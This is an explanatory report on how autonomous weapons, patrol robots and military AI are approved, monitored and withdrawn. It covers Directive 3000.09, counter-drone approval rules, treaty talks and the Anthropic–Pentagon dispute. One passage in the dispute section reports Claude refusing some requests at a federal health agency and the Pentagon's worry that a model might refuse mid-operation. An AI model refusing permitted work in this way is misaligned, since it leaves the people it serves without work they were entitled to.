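In a hypothetical example, the depot's robot patrols for 6,000 hours a year and falls once every 1,000 hours, or six times a year. Someone is within reach 5% of the time, and half of the falls near a person cause a serious injury. The owner can then expect 0.15 serious injuries a year (6 × 0.05 × 0.5), or one about every seven years. If the robot's job is to block people, someone may be within reach half the time, and the expected number of serious injuries rises to 1.5 a year. The owner can't reuse the old assessment for the new role, even though the robot is as stable as before.

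Engineers usually try to change the design first, then add barriers or protective devices, and rely on warnings and training only for the risk that remains. A wheeled base would prevent most of the six falls, but a sign telling contractors to keep their distance works only if they read it and have enough room to do so.

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for its application and the space it works in. A buyer can therefore install a compliant robot dangerously, for example at the top of a staircase. The standard is also better suited to an arm bolted to the floor, which normally stays in place without power, than to a robot that falls over when it loses power.

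A separate standard, ISO 25785-1, intended for industrial robots that must balance actively, was still in preparation in 2025. A maker can design a robot to a draft, but the committee may change it before publication, so an owner whose supplier cites this standard should ask which version the supplier used and what its status is.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation is due to apply from January 2027. Agility plans to give customers early access to Digit 5 in the first half of that year, so any units it sells in the EU would probably have to meet the new rules. European product law lets makers assess many products themselves but requires an outside body to assess some of the riskier ones. The owner should ask whether Agility or an outside body assessed the software that detects people, since the robot's safety depends on that software.

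The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI it classes as high-risk, but excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the use, so the same humanoid could fall under the Act in a warehouse and outside it in an army depot. The EU changed the Act's timetable in 2026, so dates in older brochures may be wrong. A depot owner who buys the warehouse version can still ask for the safety documents the maker prepared for civilian customers.

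### The law that applies to every weapon

A military lawyer has to ask whether soldiers can use a weapon lawfully, which is a different question from whether it is safe to stand next to. Three rules of the law of war matter most:

- **Distinction:** soldiers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians.
- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if they expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
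- **Precaution:** they must do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and must cancel an attack if the target turns out not to be military.

Recognition tests are most useful for judging distinction, but even then the judgement depends on where the weapon will be used. Suppose a weapon detects 95% of missile launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for them. In a closed military area with 10 launchers and 90 other vehicles, about 91% of the vehicles it identifies as launchers are launchers. On a road with 10 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, only about 9% are. A lawyer who approved the weapon for the military area could hardly approve it for the road, even though its error rates are the same.

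Proportionality is harder to test, because it depends on the value of the target and on who is nearby at the time. The duty to cancel an attack is a problem for any weapon that nobody can contact, such as an attack drone that has lost its link.

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts its own review and doesn't have to publish the result, so outsiders usually can't tell how thorough the review was. The United States hasn't joined the treaty, but its own rules require legal reviews.

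A learned system makes it less clear when a weapon counts as new. If engineers retrain a drone's recognition software on pictures from another country, the airframe and warhead stay the same, but the drone may now attack different objects.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. The definition includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who can stop them.

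The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a single target or a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank doesn't. A pilot who sends a drone after four tanks on his screen is using it semi-autonomously. If he instead tells it to attack any tank of that model in the valley, the drone selects the target.

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The exemptions are wide, as these examples show:

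| System | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a vehicle its pilot marked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Drone that attacks any tank of a given model | Yes | It selects the target |
| Gun that defends a staffed base against a mass drone attack, with an operator who can stop it | No | Exemption for local defence against objects |
| The same gun, set to fire at people | Yes | The exemption covers only objects |
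| Jammer that chooses which drones to jam | No | Exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
| Unarmed patrol robot | No | The directive doesn't apply |

The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons that target people. It sends them to the senior officials, who may approve them.

At the first review, the officials mostly check designs and plans, and they need a preliminary legal review. At the second, they check that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's likely countermeasures, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators must be able to understand its status and know how to switch it off. The weapon must also finish each attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or request an operator's input. A drone that keeps searching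 for three minutes after it loses its link would need a limit of this kind.

The directive makes one official responsible for establishing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it doesn't state any thresholds or set a maximum error rate. It explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not building a weapon that never fires. That is reasonable, since soldiers can die when a defence fails to fire. But two sets of officials could both follow the directive and reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

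A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially". A buyer could choose a fixed set of test cases beforehand and count any update as substantial if it changes the result in more than, say, 2% of them.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply. Reviewers must also consider the Pentagon's principles for AI, which project teams evidently follow unevenly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of ten officials surveyed by congressional auditors said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the related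 guidelines.

### The update due in September 2026

These rules may be about to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by late November. It may have issued one without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine, so a supplier or commander should confirm which edition is in force before relying on the 2023 text.

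The intended changes in the update are only partly clear. According to CSIS, the memorandum is meant to ensure that the directive keeps pace with rapidly evolving capabilities. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises one aim as ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. It is unclear from either aim whether the update will keep the reviews by three officials or widen the exemptions, which would matter most to someone seeking approval.

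### Systems that neither route covers

Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, and targeting software on a server may not count as one. If the Pentagon accepted CSIS's argument that such software is a weapon system, the software would at least get a legal review, as a bomb's guidance system does. The case for this is strongest where the software discards most possible targets before anyone sees them.

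It is hard to decide which software the senior officials should review. The Pentagon has more than 300 projects with AI, according to KJZZ. If each issued four updates a year and the officials had to review every one, they would face 1,200 reviews a year, or almost five each working day. They would soon be approving updates they hadn't read. Most of these projects presumably have nothing to do with targets, so the Pentagon could review software as a weapon only if one wrong output, left uncorrected, would change what a weapon hits. This rule would still cover some stock-keeping programs.

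The rules leave a different gap for the depot's robot. The AI Act doesn't cover it because its use is military, Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover it because it is unarmed, and the industrial standards weren't written for a robot patrolling among soldiers. Other rules, such as those on workplace safety, will still apply, but none of them sets a limit on how many depot personnel a robot may wrongly stop.

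He can write his own approval, borrowing from both routes. The approval should name the software version, the role, the rooms and the hours. It should set the highest acceptable rates of misses, false alarms and falls before the tests begin, so that nobody can adjust the limits to fit the results. It should also list the changes that cancel it, such as a heavier battery or a new uniform. The American idea of deciding twice is worth copying, because an early review can stop a bad plan before the depot has paid for 500 hours of trials. Once it has spent that much, it is hard to say no. Someone who doesn't depend on the project's success should sign both decisions.

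### Faster approval for counter-drone systems

In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approval of systems that defend American bases and other sites against drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, describes a five-page memo dated 28 September that treats slow approvals as a danger in themselves. ExecutiveGov sets out its main terms:

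- Lawyers should complete a weapon's legal review within ten days of receiving the required information. Passive sensors and other systems that aren't weapons don't need an extensive review.
- If another service or agency has already cleared a system for the same use, approvers have to use its documents. The services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk.
- If tests point to low or manageable risk, approvers issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while others complete the paperwork.
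- Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force, JIATF-401. If an approver doesn't reply within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.

The memo shortens safety and legal reviews but doesn't change the rules on when troops may use these systems. The shorter reviews matter because many of these systems won't get a senior review under Directive 3000.09. The exemptions can cover a jammer, for example, or a gun that shoots down drones over a staffed base. For exempt systems, the shortened reviews and the directive's testing requirements may be the main checks before use.

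The argument for speed is serious, because a base without a defence is also at risk. Suppose drones have a 2% chance each month of damaging such a base. Over six more months of testing, the chance of damage is 11% (1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.11). Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the new system has a flaw which only those tests would find, and that the flaw would make it fire at a friendly or civilian aircraft in 1% of months. Using the system immediately then carries about a 0.6% chance of such an error over the six months. If the system would stop every attack, waiting is worthwhile only if the error is at least about 20 times as bad as the damage to the base. Shooting down an airliner full of people is clearly that much worse than a hole in a hangar roof. An error by a cheap jammer at a remote site probably isn't that serious, so months of delay would be hard to defend there.

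Hegseth is right to count delay as a risk, provided that approvers consider the risk of approving a system just as carefully. The reporting rules don't encourage this. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that under a version of the guidance dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. ExecutiveGov's account mentions no similar duty for officials who approve a system.

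The corrected version also sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser, where the earlier text had named a deputy general counsel. The change may be purely administrative, but the reviews now pass through an organisation whose job is to get the systems out quickly.

How much evidence the shorter process loses depends on what information the lawyers can require, since the ten days begin only when they have it. Ten days may be plenty even if they insist on results from night trials and from a site near an airport. But if they have to accept whatever the maker supplies, they will have little evidence to review and so will finish on time.

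Reusing other people's tests saves months when the conditions match. A jammer's power output is the same in Texas and Alaska, but a learned detector's false-alarm rate may change with location, as Venkat and Anjali found when they moved their detector. Approvers should therefore treat a new site as a material change for the detector, even if the gun next to it needs no new review. The task force adopted standard testing guidelines in March, which should at least make results from different sites easier to compare.

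Interim approvals are probably the best part of the memo, because real use can supply evidence that a test range can't. They need an end date and a limit on the number of sites, and the operators have to log every wrong identification. A finding of "low or manageable risk" should also rest on a stated number of trials. Thirty trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. Temporary approvals could also become permanent, because withdrawing a defence that seems to work would look like accepting the risk of inaction.

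### Who checks the tests

Approval also depends on who ran the tests. Directive 3000.09 gives a large role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office. The office oversees standards for realistic trials, approves the test plans of major programmes and evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards. It also sets rules for collecting data after a weapon enters service.

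Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office's staff in May 2025. The case for cutting is that the Army, Navy and Air Force already have their own testers, so a central office repeats some of their work. But the services also want the weapons, and an outsider is more likely to question a trial held only in daylight. The directive requires rigorous tests whether or not the central office oversees a weapon. With fewer people there, the organisations asking for approval are likely to decide more of what counts as rigorous.

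The GAO found other weaknesses in December 2025. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* reports that the department's policies didn't fully reflect four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing repeatedly, using detailed digital models of the product and getting regular feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, on written agreements with users about their feedback.

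The report also contains a good argument for speed, since major programmes now expect to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 years in 2019. But the GAO's remedy is to begin testing sooner, which could save time without losing evidence. If testers find in the second month that a detector mistakes birds for drones, engineers can retrain it while others are still building the launcher. Finding the fault in the last month would force a choice between delaying the system and fielding it with the fault.

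### The treaty talks in Geneva

Each country approves its own autonomous weapons. For more than ten years, governments have discussed common rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They still have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules, and about 100 countries wanted such rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions require consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked the proposal.

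*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the parties reached a compromise on 21 November after overnight talks. A group of government experts has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The experts now have to produce a text as well as discuss the issue, but the countries that opposed binding rules this year can do so again in 2028.

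The main positions differ in what they would let a military approve:

- **The United States** has a domestic policy that permits autonomous weapons after review, and it opposed a commitment to binding rules.
- **Russia** went further and slowed the talks themselves. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that its objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings.
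- **China** is not among the opponents named in reports of the conference. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it proposed banning only "unacceptable" weapons, which it defined narrowly. One condition was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so a weapon with an off switch would escape the ban.
- **The Red Cross** wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. In August the ICRC argued that the experts' existing draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations.

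Ukraine uses drones that finish an attack by themselves, yet LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists it among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol on autonomous weapons. The two may be compatible. If a treaty defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects its own target, a drone that follows the vehicle its pilot marked could remain legal.

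Supporters of a treaty say time is short. Experts told Al-Monitor (2026) in August that there had been no confirmed use of a fully autonomous weapon to target people directly. It is easier to ban a weapon before armies depend on it. Opponents can reply that a ban would be hard to verify, since inspectors can't see from outside what a drone's software allows it to do.

Countries that want binding rules could also negotiate elsewhere. Some observers and former military officials think they should prepare to do so, according to InfoCom (2026). In October, a UN General Assembly committee passed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The resolution had the support of 163 states, and no single country could veto it. Governments took this route for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty, and if they also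 stayed out of one on autonomous weapons, two of the largest arms producers would still approve their own systems.

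## Controlling use after delivery

An approval covers one version of a system in one role and one place, and all three can change after delivery. The people responsible then have three means of control. Contract terms limit what the buyer may do with the system and what the supplier may change, monitoring shows whether the system still works as it did in the tests, and withdrawal ends its use. None of these works well alone. A supplier can't tell when a customer breaks the terms without seeing how the customer uses the system, and an owner who can't manage without the system won't withdraw it even when monitoring finds a problem.

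### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began with two contract terms restricting how the Pentagon could use Claude. By January 2026 the Pentagon could use it for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

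These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every limit and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to accept the demand. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

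Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that an army can't plan an operation around a model that may refuse to help halfway through. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government warned that people could die if this happened during active operations. The Pentagon also objects to giving a company a veto over how the country fights, because elected officials and the law already set limits.

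The evidence that Claude would refuse is fairly weak. Claude refused some requests at a federal health agency, but the agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The government also said that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms, but Amodei said publicly that the company had never objected to particular operations.

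Anthropic's best argument is that a maker knows where its product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. A robot maker can set a 20 kg load limit without trying to control how a depot is run. A lawful use may also be one that the system can't perform reliably. American policy permits autonomous weapons after review, so under an "all lawful uses" clause the Pentagon could put Claude in one even though Anthropic expects it to fail.

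The Pentagon can reply that its own tests would show whether Claude is reliable enough. This is reasonable if the tests are thorough, but less reassuring after the cuts to the independent testing office. In any case, the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The disagreement over terms therefore doesn't explain why the Pentagon also had to stop its contractors from using Claude.

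The two sides still describe the limits differently. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the court's account. Michael may have had other terms in mind, but anyone judging the dispute should read the contract rather than rely on either side's summary.

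### What the courts have decided

The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic, and the company challenged them in separate courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misapplied one of the laws, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

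On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers risks from "any person", and that the majority didn't think the law required hostile intent, while the dissenting judge thought it did. Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws, but the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin found that it retaliated for public criticism, while the appeals court found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

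Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to grant a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts under the second law but not the first.

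The appeals court's reasoning could affect other suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. The court still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, which is true of almost any supplier of a learned system. At a hearing in May, a judge in the majority called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. If unpredictability justifies excluding Anthropic, it also justifies excluding rivals that accept the Pentagon's terms, because accepting those terms doesn't make their models any safer.

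### Other suppliers' terms

Other suppliers set fewer limits on use, at least in their contracts. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so the eight companies that agreed to put their AI on classified networks presumably accepted it. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns.

OpenAI and Google have also loosened their published limits. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its usage policy in January 2024, and Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. A public policy is a poor guide to the terms of a military contract, since Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones.

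### The pledge not to arm robots

In October 2022, six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Unitree, pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses where possible. Foundation, by contrast, wants its Phantom robot to carry weapons, but promises that a person will make the final decision to use force.

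The pledge protects the public's trust in machines that will also work in shops and hospitals. Foundation can argue that an armed robot could go through a dangerous door in place of a soldier, and that one company's restraint won't stop rival armies from building armed robots.

Neither the pledge against arming robots nor Foundation's promise of a human decision does much to control how robots are used after delivery. A customer can bolt a rifle to a robot from a maker that signed the pledge, and the maker may never find out. If it does, it can withhold updates and spare parts, which would gradually weaken a fleet but wouldn't stop a robot immediately. A later software change could also remove the human decision that Foundation promises. A buyer who wants either promise to last should put it in the contract and have someone inspect the robots and their software.

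### What the GAO found about monitoring

The Pentagon has principles for AI and six "tenets" for putting them into practice, but it does not always plan the monitoring they call for. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers ten AI projects, each from a different part of the department. Officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use. Officials on four said the requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in service.

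Some of the findings are encouraging. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials on the other seven projects did expect continuous monitoring, and that nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies or begun to. The six that identified risks may also be in better shape than the four that didn't, because a team that looks hard for problems usually finds some.

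The ten projects show that not every Pentagon project has a monitoring plan, but they can't show how common the problem is. The department counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and GAO warned that its sample doesn't represent them. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%, or roughly 25 to 245 of the 378. The survey also took place in summer 2025, before Hegseth told the department to move faster in his January 2026 strategy, so it can't show what the strategy has changed.

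The staffing evidence doesn't depend on the sample. The division responsible for these principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during the office's reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still unfinished in April. The council where officials discuss such problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's advice to give the council a charter and address the staffing needs, but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

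In a January speech reported by KJZZ, Hegseth argued that slowness threatens national security more than "imperfect alignment" (AI that doesn't do quite what people intended) does. This is a serious argument for faster approval but a much weaker one against monitoring, which happens while soldiers are already using the system. Good monitoring strengthens the case for early approval, because people will notice a mistaken approval sooner. Monitoring needs staff, but seven more people would be a small addition for a department with hundreds of AI projects.

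### A working routine

The depot's owner can set up a routine before the robot's first shift.

**Logs.** For each alert, the log should record the time, the software version, the detector's score, the guard's decision and the robot's action. Without the version number, the owner can't tell whether a run of errors began with an update. The log should also record when a sensor or link was down.

Alert logs don't record the intruders a detector misses. If a scratched lens makes it miss more of them, it will raise fewer alerts and the month will look better. The owner should therefore keep testing the detector with colleagues posing as intruders, say 20 times a month. A detector that catches 95% of intruders will miss four or more of the 20 in under 2% of months, while one that has dropped to 70% will do so in about 89% of months, so four or more misses in a month are a good reason to suspend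 the detector.

Guards should report near misses as well as injuries, such as a robot that stumbled beside someone without falling. The reports should go to somebody who didn't choose the robot, and guards shouldn't be penalised for making them. The contract should also require the maker to pass on reports from other customers. If a fault causes one stumble a year at each of 50 sites, each owner sees what looks like an isolated accident, but the maker receives nearly one report a week.

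Large buyers can also share their experience. In April 2026, GAO found that the Pentagon's policies didn't require officials to collect lessons from buying AI, such as which contract terms on testing had worked.

**Thresholds for suspension.** The owner should decide in advance what will take the robot out of service, because after an accident he will be under pressure to explain it away. A serious injury should suspend it at once. Lesser events need a number. Suppose the owner approved the robot on the basis of six falls a year, or one every two months on average, and a worn joint then raises the rate to two a month. If falls happen independently, the choice of threshold has these effects:

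| Suspend after | Chance of suspending a sound robot in a given month | Chance of catching the worn one in a given month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 falls in a month | 9% | 59% |
| 3 falls in a month | 1.4% | 32% |
| 4 falls in a month | 0.2% | 14% |

A threshold of two would stop a robot that is working properly about once a year, which is acceptable if a fall could break someone's leg. A false suspension would do more harm in an air-defence unit, since it would leave the base exposed. The unit might choose a higher threshold but switch to closer supervision before reaching it.

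**Retesting after updates.** The owner can first run the new version on 1,000 recorded cases and compare the individual errors as well as the totals. Both versions might get 970 right, but if 25 of the new version's 30 errors are on cases the old version got right, it now fails in situations where the guards have learned to trust it.

The next step is to run the new detector on live video for two weeks while the old one still controls the alerts. At the depot, about 5,000 people would pass in that time. A new walking policy can't be tested this way because only one version can move the legs at a time, so it needs physical trials.

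Full trials of a new walking policy take 500 hours, so monthly updates from the maker would require 6,000 hours of trials a year, as many as the robot in the earlier risk example spends on patrol. The owner would do better to accept one or two large updates a year and install security fixes separately. The contract should let the owner postpone an update, keep the old version and get security fixes without a new model. If the model runs in the maker's cloud, the contract should also forbid the maker from changing it without notice.

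An owner needs a way to work without a learned system, because it may lose even one that works well to a court ruling, a dispute over terms or a supplier's bankruptcy. The Pentagon wanted to get rid of Claude, but Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that it also required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months. According to Freedom Bunker, the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support the Iran campaign even after the talks had collapsed. An organisation this dependent on a system can't suspend it overnight if it starts making mistakes.

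On the monthly night without the robot, the depot's owner learns whether he could manage without it. He should also keep the gate records and guard rotas in a form he can use without the maker's software, and make sure the contract requires the supplier to help with a handover.

### Who answers for harm

If the robot blocks a contractor at the top of a staircase and he steps back and falls, several people may have contributed to the fall, and they are responsible for different things.

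**The operator** answers for what he did with the time and information he had. A guard who saw a contractor's badge and sent the robot anyway is at fault, while one who had ten seconds and a blurred picture probably isn't. In war, an operator who fires because the system mislabelled the target usually hasn't committed a war crime, since most war crimes require intent or something close to it.

The commander is responsible for the decision to use the system in a particular place and role. A commander who sends a robot onto a staircase when its approval excluded staircases can't blame the software. Commanders can also be criminally responsible for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. This rule doesn't fit machines well, because a robot can't commit a crime. But a commander who ignores a log full of wrong identifications is still responsible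 for continuing to use the system.

**The maker** may have to pay if a defect caused the fall. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and can cover a faulty update. Military suppliers often have more protection. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 US Supreme Court decision, a contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. It isn't clear how a court would apply this to a learned system, because nobody can write a complete specification for one. Contracts can also assign responsibility in advance. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the data in Maven, so a military that wants Maven to detect outdated records has to make that an explicit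 duty in the contract.

The state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, whichever person or machine made the mistake. It is therefore the easiest party to identify, though not the easiest to hold to account. The UN mission on Minab could conclude that the United States had failed to verify its target, but it couldn't force the government to compensate the families.

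If something goes wrong, everyone may blame someone else. The guard may claim to have followed the screen, the commander to have relied on the approval, and the maker to have met the specification. The owner can prevent some of this by recording by name, before the robot starts work, who checks the alerts, who can suspend the robot, who accepts updates and who pays an injured contractor while responsibility is disputed. The owner must also keep the logs away from anyone whose mistakes might be recorded in them.
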